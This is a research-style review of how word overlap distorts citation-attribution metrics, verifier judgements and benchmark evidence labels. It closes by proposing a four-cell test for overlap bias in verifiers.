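Shared words can raise an attribution score even if the model doesn't use them to choose its citations. This happens when the scoring formula counts shared words, when a verifier wrongly treats them as support, or when a benchmark's builders used them to decide which documents are evidence.

### ROUGE as an attribution score

Schreieder and colleagues list ROUGE among the metrics that researchers have repeatedly used to measure attribution. Used this way, ROUGE compares the generated text with its sources, so a model can raise its score by copying. They note that it "measures lexical similarity rather than attribution" and does not assess citation quality. About half of the papers they surveyed used a measure of lexical overlap (14 of 28 from 2023 and 50 of 96 from 2024). These counts include all uses of such measures, including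 comparing answers with a reference answer, which is easier to defend.

ROUGE can score a source that contradicts a claim higher than one that supports it. One example is the claim "A coup attempt took place in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004". The source "No coup attempt took place in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004" contradicts it but contains 10 of its 11 words, for a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.91. The source "Soldiers tried to seize power in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004" supports it but contains only 6, for a recall of 0.55.

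*When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), which tests models on biomedical claims, uses ROUGE more narrowly, to detect copied evidence, empty evidence and gross mismatches. It advises against ranking systems by overlap, because overlap does not distinguish a faithful paraphrase from a hallucinated sentence with the same terms. Overlap is also worth reporting next to a verifier's score. Gao and colleagues got almost perfect citation scores from a verifier by copying passages, and a very high ROUGE score would have exposed the copying.

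### Supporting and refuting passages

SciFact's claims share almost as many words with refuting passages as with supporting ones (an average Jaccard overlap of 0.055 versus 0.064). In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, the verifier AttrScore-3B gave the supporting passages an average support score of 0.83 and the refuting ones 0.50. The verifier must therefore be using more than word overlap to distinguish the two groups.

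An average of 0.50 for passages that contradict the claim is still high. In a set of 208 pairs, the verifier at its normal setting accepted 90% of the supported pairs but rejected only 54% of the unsupported ones. Its overall accuracy still reached about 77% because roughly two thirds of the pairs were supported. On another 802 pairs, it accepted 94% of the supported pairs and rejected 48% of the unsupported ones. With a different prompt, the same model accepted 87% and rejected 72%, so part of its leniency came from the instructions.

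Other verifiers made the opposite mistake. GPT-4o rejected 92% of the unsupported pairs but accepted only 46% of the supported ones. DeBERTa-NLI, a small entailment model, rejected 97% of the unsupported pairs and accepted only 25% of the supported ones. When Goo and colleagues ran five verifiers on the same AI-written answers, the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. A citation score is therefore hard to interpret without the verifier's name and its error rates on supported and unsupported pairs.

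These results do not establish that shared words caused AttrScore's errors. Supporting and refuting passages had similar overlap, so the comparison shows that AttrScore can partly tell them apart, but not how its verdicts would change if overlap changed. Testing that requires pairs with the same support but different overlap.

Word matching can still help find passages for a verifier to check. On QASA, BM25 ranked the labelled passage first for 69% of questions, compared with 58% for AttrScore's support score. Goo and colleagues therefore use BM25 to find a candidate replacement for a bad citation, and the verifier to check whether the replacement supports the claim.

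### Do verifiers mistake shared words for support?

Many verifiers are entailment models, which can mistake word overlap for entailment. In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but often does not follow from it. "The army accused the rebels" and "The rebels accused the army" would be such a pair. Leading models of the time, including BERT, usually classified the second sentence as following from the first.

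In *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested more recent verifiers on CAQA, a benchmark of about 161,000 items. They built it from a knowledge graph, a database of facts that each link two things by a named relation. They deleted one of the facts needed for an answer to create partial support, replaced the answer with something else of the same type to create a contradiction, and chose other facts about the same subject as irrelevant evidence. ChatGPT then turned the facts into sentences.

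The table gives F1 scores for each category. The first four models had no examples or training for the task, and the researchers trained the last one on CAQA.

| Verifier | Full support | Partial support | Contradiction | Irrelevant | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.771 | 0.456 | 0.745 | 0.473 | 0.630 |
| GPT-4o | 0.769 | 0.445 | 0.598 | 0.626 | 0.630 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.629 | 0.266 | 0.701 | 0.471 | 0.571 |
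| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.688 | 0.168 | 0.547 | 0.609 | 0.544 |
| Vicuna-13B, trained | 0.942 | 0.923 | 0.939 | 0.923 | 0.933 |

Verifiers often accepted partial support as full support. In a sample of 200 partially supported answers, people judged that the citations supported 58% of the facts. The figure was 84% with GPT-4 and 93% with GPT-3.5. This error matters most for questions that need several documents, because the verifier then gives full credit to a model that cites only the last document in a chain.

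GPT-4's overall score was 0.685 when a single citation supported the answer and 0.451 when the answer needed a chain of facts. Hu and colleagues conclude that complex cases are usually harder for all the verifiers. Their table supports this for the GPT models but less clearly for the others. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, scored 0.545 on single citations and 0.549 on chains.

Hu and colleagues attribute many of the errors to shared keywords. In their example, an answer names the soundtrack of a video game, but the citation says only that someone designed the game. Verifiers often accept the citation because both texts mention the game.

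That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary shared words while keeping support the same. The scores also don't consistently follow overlap. The irrelevant citations should share the fewest words with the answer, since they have only the subject in common, but GPT-4 did about as badly on them as on partial support. It did much better on contradictions, which keep everything except the answer. Some of this may come from the scoring, because a verifier that calls an irrelevant citation contradictory loses F1 even though it correctly rejects the citation.

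Training raised scores above 0.9, but the improvement did not carry over well to other data. On 215 hand-labelled answers from ALCE, the trained Vicuna-13B scored only 0.38 overall. In the sample of partially supported answers, it judged 18% of the facts to be supported, while people found 58%. It may have learned to recognise how CAQA's builders edited citations, which would be another shortcut.

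### Evidence from newer verifiers

Newer verifiers also accept claims more often when the claims share nouns with the source. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) uses 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video. Three verifiers (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2) compared each claim with the video's transcript, title and description. They judged 3.7% to 18.7% of the claims unsupported, depending on the verifier and subject area.

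The researchers then used logistic regression to relate these verdicts to features of the claims. The coefficients for noun overlap, the share of a claim's noun phrases that occur in the video's text, were between −1.6 and −3.1. With the other measured features equal, a claim's odds of being judged unsupported are therefore 5 to 21 times lower if all its noun phrases occur in that text than if none do.

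An unbiased verifier could produce this correlation too, because a claim that introduces a name or percentage absent from the video has less overlap and is more likely to be unsupported. The researchers also grouped the claims into four cells by noun overlap and similarity in meaning, but neither is an independent measure of support.

Comparisons with human labels show good agreement but cannot rule out a bias. One annotator labelled 101 claims, of which Gemini 3 Flash had accepted about half and rejected about half. The annotator found 46 unsupported claims, and Gemini had rejected all of them. However, the sample included only 50 accepted claims, so even with no errors among them, the true error rate for accepted claims could be as high as about 6%. Gemini accepted about 95% of the full set of claims, so it could have missed about as many unsupported claims as it caught.

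*Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) examines how language models' judgements of summaries vary with the overlap between generated and human-written text. The models handled paraphrase better than overlap metrics did, but the order of the summaries affected their judgements more when the generated summaries resembled the human-written ones. Choosing between summaries is a different task from judging whether a source supports a claim, so this is only indirect evidence about citation verifiers. A controlled test of current verifiers would be more informative than any of these results.

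Even a verifier without overlap bias would measure only part of what makes a citation good. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had people rate citations from 1 to 5. Scores from an entailment model given only the cited passages correlated with those ratings at about 0.42, while their own metric, which also uses the question, the full response and the uncited passages, reached 0.73. They did not test word overlap, but a scorer that is also given the uncited passages can detect when a model has passed over a better source for one that shares more words with its response.

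### Labels made by matching words

If benchmark builders label evidence by searching for the answer, matching words becomes correct by definition. In the coup example, a search for "28 March 2004" finds the document that dates the coup attempt and one about a trade fair on the same day, but misses the document that identifies Kinshasa as the capital. A program that cites every document containing the date would get full marks. A model that cites only the two documents a reader needs would lose credit for including the Kinshasa document and for leaving out the trade fair.

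CiteControl's version of RepliQA comes close to this, because its evidence paragraphs had to contain the answer verbatim. Its labels are still more reliable than a bare text search, since people marked those paragraphs first. The step order in NeoQA's two-step questions is a clearer case, since it depends entirely on overlap with the answer.

To avoid labelling passages, researchers in open-domain question answering, where a system searches a large collection, have counted any passage that contains the answer's text as correct. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of scoring on long PDF documents. The table covers 46 questions for which another page repeated a needed fact, and shows the share for which each retriever's top-ranked page counted as correct. ColQwen2 is a retriever that works from images of the pages.

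| Retriever | Original evidence page | Any page with the answer's text | Any page that states the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 19.6% | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| ColQwen2 | 43.5% | 39.1% | 56.5% |

ColQwen2 leads by 13 points when the scorer accepts any page that states the fact. The lead falls to about 4 points when the scorer searches for the answer's text instead. With 46 questions, each question is worth about 2 points, so the exact size of each lead is uncertain. A smaller lead makes sense, however, because a text search misses pages that present the fact in a chart or in different words. For 46% of all 208 questions in this experiment, no evidence page contained the answer's text.

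### Facts stated in several places

Labels can also be too narrow. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a question about a poll on mudslinging in elections, where the answer is 92%. The benchmark labels a chart on page 7 as the evidence, but the same number appears in the text on page 7 and in another chart and a sentence on page 34. A model that cites page 34 gives the reader enough to verify the answer, yet the benchmark marks the citation wrong.

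To find out how common this is, they took 420 questions from MMLongBench-Doc and MMDocRAG and looked for every place that states a fact needed for the answer. The language model Claude made the annotations, and two people independently checked 60 questions. In the main MMLongBench-Doc sample, 19.5% of the questions had an exact copy of a needed fact outside the labelled evidence. In MMDocRAG, 28.1% of the questions had an unlabelled passage or image that supplied a needed fact on its own. The human reviewers also found copies that Claude had missed, so the true shares are probably higher, perhaps around a third.

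They then rescored the citations of 91 systems on MMDocRAG. Of the citations marked wrong under the original labels, 11.4% contained an exact copy of a needed fact, or 19.1% if looser restatements count. Most of these citations were therefore wrong, at least by this measure. The larger problem was evidence that the benchmark counted as missing. For 29.3% of it, the system had already cited a copy, and another 31.0% stated no needed fact.

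The original scoring also rewards systems for citing every labelled copy of the same fact. When the researchers gave full credit for citing one copy, 11.4% of the pairs among the 65 better systems switched order. (The share of valid citations marked wrong is the same by coincidence.) A trained version of Qwen2.5-14B, which cited few passages, rose from 20th to 4th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cited many, fell from 9th to 19th. GPT-4.1 stayed first.

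String matching did not repair the labels. Yuan and colleagues searched the passages for the numbers and quoted phrases in each fact and compared the matches with the human review. Matching found 68% of the true links between facts and passages, but only 21% of the links it proposed were correct. A figure such as "41%" can occur many times in a report with different meanings. At least 63% of the valid unlabelled citations pointed to an image that restated a text, or the reverse, which also makes matching harder. Matching might do better on plain text, but repeated numbers would still be a problem.

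Two small vision-language models did better, but both missed some true links. The first found 58% of them, and 78% of the links it proposed were correct. For the second, the figures were 87% and 65%. A more promising approach is to use matching only to propose candidates and then check each one. In a related test, checking candidates with a model raised the share that were correct from 39% to 76%.

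Benchmark builders could also find many missing labels with little reading by checking the unlabelled passages and images that at least half of the systems cite. These were valid evidence in 30% of cases, compared with 0.4% for unlabelled items cited by fewer than a quarter of the systems.

Copies also distort tests that remove evidence to see whether a model needs it. Yuan and colleagues covered the labelled evidence in documents that also contained a copy, and four models still answered 76% to 94% of the questions they had previously got right. When they covered every known copy, this fell to 20% to 53%. Covering only the labelled evidence can therefore make a model seem to answer from memory when it has read the fact elsewhere in the document. Builders who use this test to label evidence may also discard questions with copies. DocAttriBench, a benchmark built this way, kept 68% of the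 questions without copies and 37% of those with copies, although the researchers could not confirm that its filter caused the difference.

### A four-cell check for verifiers

To test a verifier for overlap bias, a researcher can sort pairs of claims and documents by overlap and by support, then compute the verifier's accuracy in each of the four cells. Human annotators should decide whether each document supports its claim, without seeing the overlap scores or the verifier's verdicts. For the claim "A coup attempt took place in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004", the four documents could be:

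| Overlap | Supports the claim | Does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| High (10/11) | "The coup attempt took place in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004" | "No coup attempt took place in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004" |
| Low (6/11) | "Soldiers tried to seize power in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004" | "Heavy rain flooded streets in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004" |

A difference between columns in the same row shows whether the verifier detects support, because overlap is constant within a row. Support is constant within a column, so comparing its rows shows how much the verifier's verdict depends on overlap.

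In ordinary benchmark data, most pairs fall into the cells where overlap and support agree. These invented counts for 1,000 pairs show a possible consequence. The last column is for a rule that accepts every document with high overlap and rejects the rest.

| Cell | Pairs | Verifier correct | Verifier accuracy | Overlap rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High overlap, support | 450 | 441 | 98% | 450 |
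| High overlap, no support | 50 | 15 | 30% | 0 |
| Low overlap, support | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 |
| Low overlap, no support | 450 | 441 | 98% | 450 |
| All | 1,000 | 927 | 92.7% | 900 |

The verifier accepts 70% of the unsupported documents with high overlap, even though its overall accuracy is 92.7%. Reporting accuracy separately would not reveal the problem either, since it would be 94.2% for supported pairs and 91.2% for unsupported pairs. The problem is easier to see in the average accuracy across the four cells, which is 71.5%. The overlap rule scores 50% on the same measure.

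Such a verifier could badly misjudge two equally good systems. Suppose each makes 100 citations, 60 of which support the claim. If all the first system's citations have high overlap, the verifier accepts about 87 (98% of 60 plus 70% of 40). If all the second system's citations have low overlap, it accepts about 37 (60% of 60 plus 2% of 40).

The check can also be used to correct the scores. Within one level of overlap:

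true share supported = (share accepted − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

For the first system, this gives (0.868 − 0.70) / (0.98 − 0.70) = 0.60, which is the true share. But the correction needs good estimates of the error rates. With 15 correct verdicts out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy in that cell runs from about 19% to 44%. Using those limits in place of 30% would put the first system's true share anywhere from about 35% to 73%. Researchers should therefore add pairs to the two rare cells, even though most natural data falls into the other two.

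The cell with high overlap and no support should include different kinds of failure, because verifiers may handle them differently. SciFact's refuting passages provide contradictions and CAQA's edited citations provide partial support, and the two are worth reporting separately. For a first test on newer verifiers, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello have published 203 human-labelled claims with each verifier's verdict and the noun overlap. These claims could fill all four cells without new labels, though some cells may be small.
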